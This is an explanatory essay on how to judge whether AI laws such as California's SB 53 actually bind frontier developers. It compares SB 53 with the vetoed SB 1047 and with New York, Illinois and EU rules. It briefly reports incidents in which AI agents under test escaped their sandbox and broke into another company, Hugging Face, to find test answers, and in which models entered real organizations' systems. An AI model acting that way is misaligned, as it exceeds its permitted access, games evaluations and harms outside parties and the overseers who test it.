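# Symbolic and Enforceable AI Laws: How to Tell Whether a Law Changes What AI Developers Do

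## What symbolic and enforceable laws are

A symbolic law mainly expresses a position or reassures the public, and does little or nothing to change the conduct it regulates. An enforceable law sets a definite duty, someone is able to detect a breach, and an authority can impose a consequence for it. Governments have passed AI laws of both kinds, and it is often hard to tell from a law's text alone how it will affect the companies it covers.

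California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies that train the most capable AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, reports that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, in search of the test's answers. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report and that the state had learned of it through voluntary public disclosure. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news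 outlet, that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The law was in force and carried fines, and the officials said they applied it as written. But the hearing could not settle whether it had changed anything that OpenAI or its competitors did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying at all, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

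SB 53 is one of many AI bills. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 in 2025, nearly double the number from the year before. States enacted almost 150 of them, while Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The state bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems, so readers can infer little from the total about how many affect the companies that train the largest models, and nothing about how many changed anyone's conduct.

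### The terms

A law can lack any one element in the definition of an enforceable law while having the others. A rule that developers must "act responsibly" contains no definite duty, because nobody could say when a company had broken it. A rule that developers must guard their models against theft may be definite but still unenforceable if no inspector may look at the safeguards. If a duty is definite and checkable but breaking it can't lead to a consequence such as a fine, an order or the loss of a license, the regulator can do nothing after finding a breach. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek in court. "Enforceable" describes this power to act, so the law remains enforceable even if the Attorney General never sues.

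Symbolic law is harder to define. The legal theorist Fernández Blanco (2025) sets two conditions for it in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*. First, the law must fail in practice, because people disregard it, officials do not apply it, or it misses its goals. Second, it must have a further meaning that some part of the community values more than the rule's literal content. Failure alone is not enough. In some cities, nearly everyone ignores the rule against jaywalking, but nobody treats that rule as a statement of values. The sponsors' intent is not part of the test, since a law they meant seriously can still become symbolic.

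Fernández Blanco also treats symbolism as a matter of degree, and finds it more often in single provisions than in whole statutes. SB 53 shows why it is better to examine single provisions. The act, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. But the penalty section applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company has the same duty to report but faces no civil penalty under that section if it fails to do so. For incidents involving less powerful models, the act only encourages reporting. Whether SB 53's reporting rule is enforceable therefore depends on the company and the model.

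Two further terms describe ways a law's effect can differ from its wording. Paper compliance means producing the documents or creating the offices a law requires without changing the underlying practice. For example, a developer might appoint a chief safety officer and publish a risk policy, but keep releasing models on the same schedule after the same tests. This is often legal, because a statute that requires only the officer and the policy has been fully obeyed. Paper compliance is a particular hazard in AI law because documents are usually the only part of a developer's safety work that the public sees.

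An expressive effect is a change in conduct that comes from a law's message about right and wrong, or about what other people will do, rather than from a sanction. *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) states the thesis that law influences behavior independently of the penalties it threatens. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, law professor Richard McAdams explains that law does this by helping people coordinate and by signaling information and beliefs. A one-way traffic sign, for example, helps drivers coordinate. Even with no police in sight, a driver has good reason to follow the sign, because drivers coming from the other end will be following it too.

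In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler designed two experiments to isolate this influence by holding the rule's sanctions and perceived legitimacy constant. Their theory applies where people have an incentive to coordinate, which limits how far it extends to AI. Developers may well want a common vocabulary for describing incidents, but they have less reason to match one another on expensive safety tests, since a company can gain time by skipping the tests its competitors run.

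### Penalties and changes in conduct

A law may or may not change conduct, whether or not it has penalties, so all four combinations are possible. People nonetheless often take a fine as proof that a law is serious. The examples in the table are invented and all concern the same imaginary country, which has five AI developers.

| | Developers change what they do | Developers carry on as before |
|---|---|---|
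| Penalty for breach | An outside laboratory must test every model before release, and a regulator can fine a developer for each day of breach. Two developers used outside testers before the law. All five do so afterwards. | Every developer must publish a safety policy or pay a fine. All five had published one before the law. |
| No penalty | A statute sets out a four-level scale for rating AI incidents, with no fine for ignoring it. Each developer used to have its own scale. Four of the five adopt the new one, because their customers want ratings they can compare. | A statute declares that AI developers should respect human dignity. All five welcome it publicly and alter nothing. |

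The law on publishing safety policies meets every part of the definition of enforceable, yet it has changed nothing. If its main effect is to reassure the public, it is also symbolic. A law can be both because "enforceable" describes the means of enforcing it and "symbolic" describes its results.

A regulator would find all five developers in compliance with both the testing law and the publication law, so compliance figures would not show how the laws' effects differ. Three developers changed their practices after the testing law took effect, while none did after the publication law. Even this before-and-after comparison is rough, because the three might have hired outside testers anyway. The proper baseline is the counterfactual, which is what the developer would have done in the same period without the law.

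Fernández Blanco similarly distinguishes three grades of obedience. In the weakest, people's behavior matches the rule, perhaps by accident. In the middle grade, they also know of the rule, and in the strictest, they act because of it. Her example is Maria, a restaurant owner under a ban on smoking indoors. Maria usually refrains for her own reasons, such as consideration for her staff and customers, but occasionally the temptation is strong and only the ban stops her.

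The same can happen with a law that seems only to copy existing practice. Suppose two of the five imaginary developers would have withdrawn their safety policies during a price war two years later, but the threat of a fine stops them. The law then has an effect, even though an observer would see no change.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

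SB 53 partly resembles the invented publication law. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety documents voluntarily, but objected that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The act goes further than the invented law because it penalizes a large developer for departing from its own published document. But the act does not fix the contents, so a developer may rewrite the document if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

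### Statutes, voluntary commitments and executive orders

Governments have used three main instruments to influence AI developers, and they differ in who makes them, who can undo them and what happens when a developer breaches them.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, in the United States usually with the signature of a president or governor. The EU AI Act counts as a statute here, though European law calls it a regulation. Statutes are the most durable of the three because undoing one normally takes another statute or a court ruling, but they can still be delayed, blocked or preempted. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and then delayed it until at least June 2026, and that federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California over free speech. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. What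 happens when someone breaks a statute depends on the remedies it provides and on whether the official who can use them chooses to act.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes, alone or with others, sometimes at a government's request. The company can withdraw it at any time. Breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself, though the company may face pressure from critics, customers and employees. However, a company that falsely tells the public it is keeping its promise may violate general laws against deceptive business practices.

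Presidents and governors issue executive orders on their own authority. An order mostly instructs government agencies, for instance to write guidance or set conditions for buying software, and an agency that ignores it answers to the president or governor. An order usually doesn't bind private developers directly, unless it uses a power granted by an existing statute or a developer wants a government contract that includes the order's terms. A successor can revoke an order by signing another, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and a court can strike one down if it exceeds the executive's powers.

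A statute can also add penalties to voluntary commitments, as California's did when it made large developers liable for breaking their own safety documents. Companies still choose most of what they promise, but the state can now sue them for breaking the promises they publish.

### Frontier developers and what outsiders can see

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because capability is hard to define in law, statutes use the amount of computation instead. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and any later training that modifies the model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue count as large and have heavier duties.

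The central document in this area is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The developer describes a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, and defines the level at which a model would count as having it. If testing shows that a new model reaches that level, the developer applies safeguards, then decides whether they are good enough to release the model to customers or use it widely inside the company. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They add that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make parts of it a legal requirement.

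Almost every step in that sequence takes place inside the company. Outsiders can read the framework and try the finished model, but they cannot watch the tests, see which results worried the staff, or learn how the model behaved before release. The agents in the Hugging Face incident included an unreleased model in an internal test. KQED pointed out that nobody in the California or federal government could say how often something similar had happened at companies that chose not to disclose it.

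The companies themselves may not know about such incidents. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had gone back through about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had not done this search until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it, and no one outside the company could have done it.

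SB 53 is meant to narrow the gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies check their claims.

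Those summaries are confidential, however, and the act exempts them and the incident reports from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The act does not require that report to cover events below the threshold, and officials judged that the Hugging Face incident fell below it.

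## Why governments pass laws that mainly send a signal

A law that changes nothing in an industry can still be useful to the people who pass it. It may calm voters, give one social group a victory over another, or end a quarrel in the legislature. Researchers have proposed a different explanation for each of these uses, based mostly on laws about alcohol, housework, pollution and discrimination. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will support such a law, where it will be weak and what will happen after it passes.

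### Reassuring the public

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman asked why large groups so often stay quiet when regulators fail to deliver what a statute promised them. Observers can see that a group is quiet, but they can't see the apathy usually offered as the explanation. People may also stay quiet because they think protest is futile or because they already have what they wanted. Edelman concentrated on the last possibility. He distinguished between people's interest in resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, and their interest in symbols that suggest someone has dealt with a threat.

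Edelman's 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, made this into a theory of business regulation. Small organized groups, such as the companies in a regulated industry, have precise information and pursue specific benefits. The unorganized public has poor information and responds to signs of protection. One statute can therefore satisfy both groups. It reassures the public, which stops watching, and the companies are then freer to ask for more than they could have gotten without it. The extracts that the economist Arnold Kling collected in Econlib's *a must read* (2010) include Edelman's examples of antitrust policy, utility regulation and banking controls. Edelman also observed that the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, emphasized public service most in the decisions that let ownership become more concentrated.

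An observer can test the theory by checking whether the provisions with the least effect on resources get the most publicity, and whether protest dies down after the law passes even if the problem remains. Reassurance should work best when a problem is frightening and hard to judge, as AI is for most voters. In a passage that Matthew Cahn quotes, Edelman wrote that ambiguity and widespread anxiety together make people eager to believe they are being protected.

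Kling applied the theory to the new US agency for consumer financial protection, then associated with Elizabeth Warren. He expected Warren to reassure the public while the bankers kept the real benefits. One of his readers asked why financial firms were fighting Warren if the agency was going to be meaningless. Another suggested they might only be pretending to fight her. If both opposition and acceptance count as evidence for the theory, the firms' reaction can't disprove it, so testing it requires a separate measure of whether a law calmed the public.

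Newig (2007), in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, compares two German measures against air pollution. He treats a 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants as substantive and the Summer Smog Act of 1995 as symbolic. The Summer Smog Act provided for driving bans on days of high ozone, but exempted cars with catalytic converters, among others. Voters had seemed ready for stricter measures. In an Emnid poll that *Der Spiegel* reported in May 1993, 72% supported banning traffic in metropolitan areas once ozone reached certain limits. But the car industry opposed even temporary speed limits, because they could set a precedent for a general limit on the motorways. After the act passed, newspaper coverage of summer smog dropped abruptly. Newig attributes the drop to the act rather than to boredom, because interest in environmental problems usually fades more gradually.

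This is good evidence for Edelman's mechanism, although it comes from one law and measures press attention rather than what voters believed. Newig also doubts that politicians simply fooled the public, and thinks citizens may be willing to be deceived. For example, a driver might tell a pollster that she favors a ban but be relieved when the law exempts her car.

### Status and position-taking

In Edelman's theory, the public accepts a symbol in place of the protection it wanted, but the sociologist Joseph Gusfield described people who wanted the symbol itself. His *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) is a history of the American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol and won national Prohibition in 1919. Many of its members were native-born, middle-class Protestants who felt their social position slipping and saw abstinence as a mark of respectability. Passing a national ban gave their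 way of life official standing over the habits of Catholic immigrants and city dwellers, whether or not anyone stopped drinking.

If Gusfield is right about a law, the two sides should divide more by identity than by financial interest, and fight harder over passage and repeal than over the enforcement budget. But the motive for a law is poor evidence of its effect. Some supporters of Prohibition, Gusfield's own case, may have cared mostly about status, but the law still changed how much people drank. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, and later recovered to between 60% and 70%.

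A government can also use a law to recognize a group without taking sides so openly. *Symbolic laws*, an article in the British magazine Prospect, gives the example of a bill against religious hatred that representatives of the Muslim minority had lobbied for. According to the article, the government wanted to show that it took their concerns seriously, and drafted the bill assuming it would rarely, if ever, be used.

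Individual citizens also support some laws to show where they stand. *How Law Matters* (Schwitters, 2016) calls such a law a "position-marker", a term taken from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A person who favors harsher sentences to appear tough on crime won't be persuaded by evidence that such sentences don't work.

Legislators have a professional reason to pass laws that mainly send a signal. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress want reelection above all, and argued that they therefore advertise their names, claim credit for benefits and take positions. A member benefits from taking a position as soon as they vote or speak, even if nothing happens afterwards. Few voters follow up. As of 2000, US surveys consistently found that 10% or fewer could name any specific vote or legislative accomplishment of their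 own representative. Mayhew's account therefore predicts that legislators will put a lot of effort into the announcement and the vote, but little into enforcement unless an organized group is watching.

Laws on popular subjects can still be detailed. Lavertu (2013) argues that organized groups expect an issue in the public eye to stay politically uncertain. They have reason to demand a detailed statute, because it leaves less for the next administration to change. A long and specific AI law may therefore reflect distrust of future officials, and its detail may be weak evidence of whether legislators wanted results.

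### Bargains and window dressing

Norway's housemaid law of 1948 limited working hours and regulated overtime for domestic servants. The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert and his colleagues interviewed housewives and maids in Oslo soon after and found that many households were not following the law. The legal sociologist John Griffiths calls the study a classic and still one of the best of its kind.

In a 1966 article, Aubert starts his explanation with the law's penalties, which were very hard to use. No inspector visited private homes, and a maid who wanted the law enforced had to complain about the family she lived with. In parliament, politicians had described the law both as an important reform and as little more than existing custom. Aubert saw this as a compromise in which reformers got a statute that recognized maids' rights, and their opponents got enforcement provisions that would disturb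 few households. The signs of such a compromise are firm duties with weak remedies, and sponsors who describe the same law in contradictory ways to different audiences.

A government that faces no opponents may also pass a law it does not intend to enforce. Political scientists call this window dressing. In *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (2019), Daniel Brinks, Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo study it in Latin America, where such laws can be aimed at foreign lenders or donors. They measure a rule's strength by comparing what happens under it with what would happen without it, so a rule that everyone obeys can still be weak. In a related study of China, *Symbolic Legitimacy and Chinese Environmental Reform* (2019), Wang argues that a state can design governance reforms to affect how legitimate it looks to its own public, apart from any results the reforms produce.

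A law weakened by compromise can have the same text as one passed as window dressing, so an observer has to look at who controls enforcement. Norway's law was weak because its supporters had to compromise to get it through parliament, and a later majority that wanted results could have fixed it. When a law is window dressing, the officials who would have to enforce it prefer not to, so stronger penalties would achieve nothing.

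### Laws that demand too much

The law professor John Dwyer argued in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) that an extremely strict duty can make a law symbolic, just as weak enforcement can. His example was section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, which required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and quickly set limits with an ample margin of safety, without weighing the cost. But some pollutants may cause cancer at any dose. Read literally, the section required a limit of zero for them, which could have closed whole industries.

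The agency avoided the problem by listing very few pollutants. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) reports that it set standards for only seven substances in two decades. Members of Congress could take credit for demanding safe air and blame the agency for failing to deliver it. In 1990, Congress named more than 100 pollutants itself and required standards based on what pollution-control technology could achieve.

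Environmental lawyers have a less forgiving explanation. Jim Pew, quoted in Earthjustice's *The Dog Ate My Clean Air Standards*, thinks the act is clear and that successive administrations refused to implement it for fear of offending powerful industries. Either explanation fits the seven standards. But Pew was speaking about twenty years after Congress replaced the impossible standard. If he is right that the delays continued, impossibility cannot have been the only cause.

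Giovinazzo (2006), in *Defending Overstatement*, agrees with Dwyer that nobody could carry out parts of the Clean Air Act as written, but thinks Congress wrote them that way on purpose and that it worked. Congress expected industry to resist and the EPA to stall, so it ordered the EPA to set national air quality standards on health grounds alone. This took away the usual excuses for doing nothing, such as cost and scientific uncertainty. Once the EPA has begun to act, the courts let it be practical about the details.

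Giovinazzo's main evidence is the 2001 Supreme Court case *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, in which industry groups challenged new standards for ozone and fine particles. Neither pollutant has a clear safe level, so a standard based only on health should have been zero, but the EPA had set both well above that. The challengers concluded that the agency must be using some other principle and should be allowed to weigh costs openly. The Court unanimously refused to allow this. Giovinazzo thought the same reasoning should prevent the EPA from refusing to regulate carbon dioxide, as it had in 2003, and the Supreme Court did reject that refusal in 2007.

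Giovinazzo calls a mandate symbolic if nobody can meet it literally. Such a law can still force large changes in conduct. His case differs from Dwyer's partly because the agency had fewer ways to avoid an impossible demand. Under section 112, which Dwyer studied, it could simply not list a substance. It could not avoid the air quality standards as easily, because the act required it to review them every five years and outsiders could sue.

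### How companies give a vague law its meaning

A law can also become symbolic after it passes, even if legislators meant it to work. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this argument from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by writing equal-opportunity policies, opening offices to administer them and setting up complaint procedures. As Edelman described in a 1992 article, employers could use these measures to show attention to the law while leaving managers a good deal of freedom. Lawyers and personnel managers then recommended the measures to other employers, until adopting them became the normal way to comply.

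Courts, in turn, increasingly deferred to such policies and procedures between 1965 and 1999, according to a 2011 analysis by Edelman and four colleagues of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases. Judges often inferred fair treatment from the fact that the policies and procedures existed, and were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes from inside the organizations it is supposed to regulate.

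This is how courts can come to treat paper compliance as full compliance. It requires only an unclear duty and a regulated industry that interprets it first, even if no politician acted cynically. AI developers were well placed to do this because SB 53 based large developers' duties on the safety frameworks that several of them were already publishing. Under Edelman's theory, the important question is whether officials check that a company's safeguards work or only that its framework describes some.

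### When a weak law can still change conduct

Sunstein's 1996 article *On the Expressive Function of Law* argues for taking legal statements seriously. One of his examples is the local ordinance that requires people to clean up after their dogs. The police rarely enforce it, but because of it, neighbors know they are entitled to object, and owners know this too. Sunstein judged a law by whether it changed social norms for the better, and did not think an admirable statement was enough to justify it.

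Richard McAdams argues in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) that laws can change behavior by conveying information, as well as by coordinating people the way a one-way sign coordinates drivers. When a city council bans smoking in restaurants, smokers learn that more people object to smoke than they had thought, and some stop smoking there to avoid a confrontation.

According to Schwitters, a precise rule can work as a signal even if people accept it only halfheartedly, and it works better when others can notice a breach and react to it. He also sees persuasion and coercion as compatible, since a credible threat of punishment can help people come to accept a rule. Outsiders can see whether a frontier developer has published a safety framework, but they can't watch its testing. An expressive effect is therefore more plausible for publication than for testing, unless employees can object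 safely.

Defenders of modest laws also argue that a weak statute prepares the way for a stronger one. Companies start keeping records, officials learn to read them, and the legislature eventually knows enough to set firmer duties. Supporters such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio saw even SB 1047, the California bill that came before SB 53, as a light-touch first step, according to Lee-Makiyama and Lozano in *Empires of Exceptionalism*.

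Murray Edelman's theory predicts the reverse, because a first step that satisfies the public removes the pressure for a second. Both sides can agree that a law starts out weak and still disagree about what it will lead to. The history of section 112 partly supports both views, because Congress did replace the failed provision with a more workable one, but took 20 years to do so.

### The veto of SB 1047

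State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to some modified versions of them. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely, and a yearly audit by an outside firm.

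Lawmakers weakened the bill before it reached the governor. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, and lawmakers made several of them in August. They dropped a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it. Mission Local reports that eight of California's Democratic members of Congress also opposed it and called the risks hypothetical in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

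Newsom's stated reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security about a fast-moving technology. This was in effect a charge that the bill was symbolic. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, who write for a free-trade research group in Brussels, make the same criticism from a free-market position. They think SB 1047 could have misled people into believing that AI was under effective control, when the bill addressed only extreme and unlikely disasters. They add that existing law already covers most harmful uses. For example, an insurer that discriminates by race breaks the law with or without AI, and so does a terrorist who builds a nuclear bomb. They also report critics' point that no existing model met the bill's thresholds, so it might not have applied to anyone at first.

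This argument uses Murray Edelman's theory to support less regulation, and it deserves the same scrutiny. A bill that covers only very large models can make voters overestimate what it does. But SB 1047 also included outside audits and a shutdown requirement, and developers had to expect some cost from those once their models passed the threshold. The lobbying suggests that they did. Newsom's objection also doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, since its main computing threshold is the same. His best reply would be that voters expect less from a transparency law, so it misleads them less. Polls taken before and after a law passes could test whether it makes people feel safer, but the veto ruled that out for SB 1047.

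### The bargain behind SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of academic experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Wiener used their work in writing SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it (large developers) |
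| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, for a first violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's duty of care, which was probably the larger loss. That duty would have let the state argue that a company's safety measures were inadequate, while the state's main argument under SB 53 is that the company departed from measures it had chosen itself.

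Industry pressure explains part of this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53. The governor's experts explain another part, because their June 2025 report emphasized transparency and reporting. But they also wanted independent checks on companies' claims. An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, and the final law did not. Expert advice can account for the move from liability to disclosure, but it poorly explains why the audits were dropped.

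Aubert's explanation fits this history best. One side got the country's first law on the safety of frontier models, which Newsom presented as combining safeguards with innovation, and the other avoided audits, a shutdown requirement and a broad duty of care. California differs from Norway, though, because its legislature removed the duties themselves, as anyone who compared the two bills could see, while the Norwegian parliament kept the duties and made the penalties hard to use.

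Murray Edelman's theory explains the companies' success, but it explains the public's response less well, because demand for regulation did not fade. By September 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and Wiener had joined other lawmakers in a similar call. However, the Hugging Face incident had happened by then, and it would have revived the issue even if SB 53 had quieted it. A fairer test would use Newig's method, counting news stories about AI safety between the signing of SB 53 and July 2026, when the incident became public.

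Mayhew's theory doesn't explain Wiener's first bill very well. A legislator who only wanted to take a position could have started with the weaker bill and avoided a fight with senior members of his own party. The theory may fit Newsom better, since he could tell one audience that he had stopped SB 1047 and another that he had signed SB 53. Dwyer's argument applies more to SB 1047 than to its successor. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 objected that scientific methods for assessing AI risks were still underdeveloped, which would have made the bill's required evaluations hard to do properly. Gusfield's theory adds little because companies with money at stake were prominent among the opponents, although Wiener's account of opponents calling his side "doomers" and "decels" does sound like a contest between two camps.

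### Telling deliberate symbolism from honest compromise

Scholars disagree about how much lawmakers' intent matters in judging whether a law is symbolic. Newig considers a 1994 German waste law nearly as ineffective as the Summer Smog Act, but less symbolic, partly because lawmakers sincerely believed in it. Fernández Blanco leaves intent out of her definition, but still thinks it wrong to call a law a deception if lawmakers passed it sincerely. Lawmakers may also be confused. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, traces inefficient measures in the EU AI Act to lawmakers' competing beliefs about what AI is.

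Legislators' intent isn't needed to judge whether SB 53 changed conduct, but it helps predict whether the legislature will repair the law. Useful evidence of intent includes what the sponsors knew and what they did later. Drafts and letters from the negotiations would show whether they accepted a provision expecting it to fail. A sponsor who compromised honestly should be able to say what he gave up, and should try to get it back when circumstances change. One who wanted only to send a signal has reason to exaggerate what the law does and to defend it after it fails. Funding is also evidence, because a legislature that wants a law enforced has to pay people to enforce it.

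On this evidence, Wiener looks like an honest compromiser. He now argues that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and he has said publicly that losing it was a mistake. The evidence on Newsom is mixed. When Mission Local asked about the veto after the incident, his spokesperson pointed to SB 53, which fits a politician who wanted the law mainly for reassurance. But she also said that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolved. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened. The company risks little by doing so until the legislature again considers a bill with audits or a duty of care. Its position on such a bill would be much better evidence of what it wants.

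## How to read an AI law for its power to bind developers

A law can bind a developer only through what its text requires and how officials can enforce it, whatever its sponsors intended. A reader can judge the law's power to bind by asking seven questions about each duty it imposes.

Most of the examples here come from SB 53 and three other laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises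 those providers.

### 1. Who is covered?

A weak coverage clause applies to no company, or lets a company escape by reorganizing. The three state laws add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a company can't get under the $500 million threshold by moving its models into a small subsidiary. The laws also cover a developer once it starts training a frontier model, so it can't avoid them by delaying release.

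Computing thresholds can go out of date. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) report in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that when SB 53 became law, outside analysts estimated that only a few models had passed 10^26 operations. They add that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below that threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

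A clause is stronger if it lets a regulator change the threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties, and it lets the European Commission change that number. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

### 2. Does the duty go beyond current practice?

A reader can check whether a law requires anything new by listing the companies it covers and marking which of them already did what it requires before legislators proposed it. If all of them did, the law may stop them from backsliding, but it won't visibly improve what they do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* concludes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. A company that wasn't following the practices it claimed would still have to change.

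The text of a law is stronger if it requires something that at least some companies don't already do, instead of only requiring them to describe what they do. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the only one of the three state laws to do so. California had dropped audits from SB 53, but the Illinois bill passed easily with them. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House.

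### 3. Can anyone say when a company has broken it?

A good test of whether a law binds developers is to draft the complaint an enforcer would file, stating what the company did, when it did it, and what the law required instead. This is easy under New York's reporting rule, which requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period began.

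A duty written in open-ended words such as "reasonable" can still bind developers. Courts regularly decide whether a doctor or driver took reasonable care, and under SB 1047 they would have done the same for AI developers. Such a duty is more likely to be weak when the regulated company decides what the words mean and nobody with authority reviews its answer.

### 4. Who can find out?

Under the weakest arrangement, officials learn of a breach only if the company reports it. A strong one lets somebody outside the company see the records. SB 315 gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again.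 The copy that goes to the state is also redacted.

The European Commission can investigate more directly. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself and demand information, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Refusing a request is itself punishable. Otherwise, a company with something to hide might do best by not answering.

Outsiders can check few legal duties just by using a model. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) had a panel of three language models judge whether a single response from a model could obey or break each of 62 rules from three AI transparency laws. The panel judged that it could for 32.3% of these rules, compared with 68.0% of those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications for their own models. Many of the legal rules instead bind the company, for example by requiring it to design a system that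 tells people they are talking to an AI. The share of rules that a single response could obey or break is probably lower for frontier safety laws, which mostly concern documents and internal procedures.

### 5. Who may act?

All three state laws leave their main penalties to the state's Attorney General, who may decide not to sue. A clause is stronger if it lets several bodies, or the people harmed by a violation, enforce the law. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits over violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that SB 53 has no such express bar and lets some employees sue over retaliation.

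The official who can enforce the law also needs the evidence. In California, developers send their summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, expressly allows the office to pass on incident reports and employees' reports but has no such provision for the summaries. New York's law directs its office to consider sending incident reports and summaries to the Attorney General.

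### 6. What is the penalty, and for which duties?

A reader should check each duty against the penalty section, because legislators sometimes leave a duty without a penalty. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years. The penalty section covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from the developer's framework, but not this duty, so the Attorney General would have trouble fining a developer just for discarding the information.

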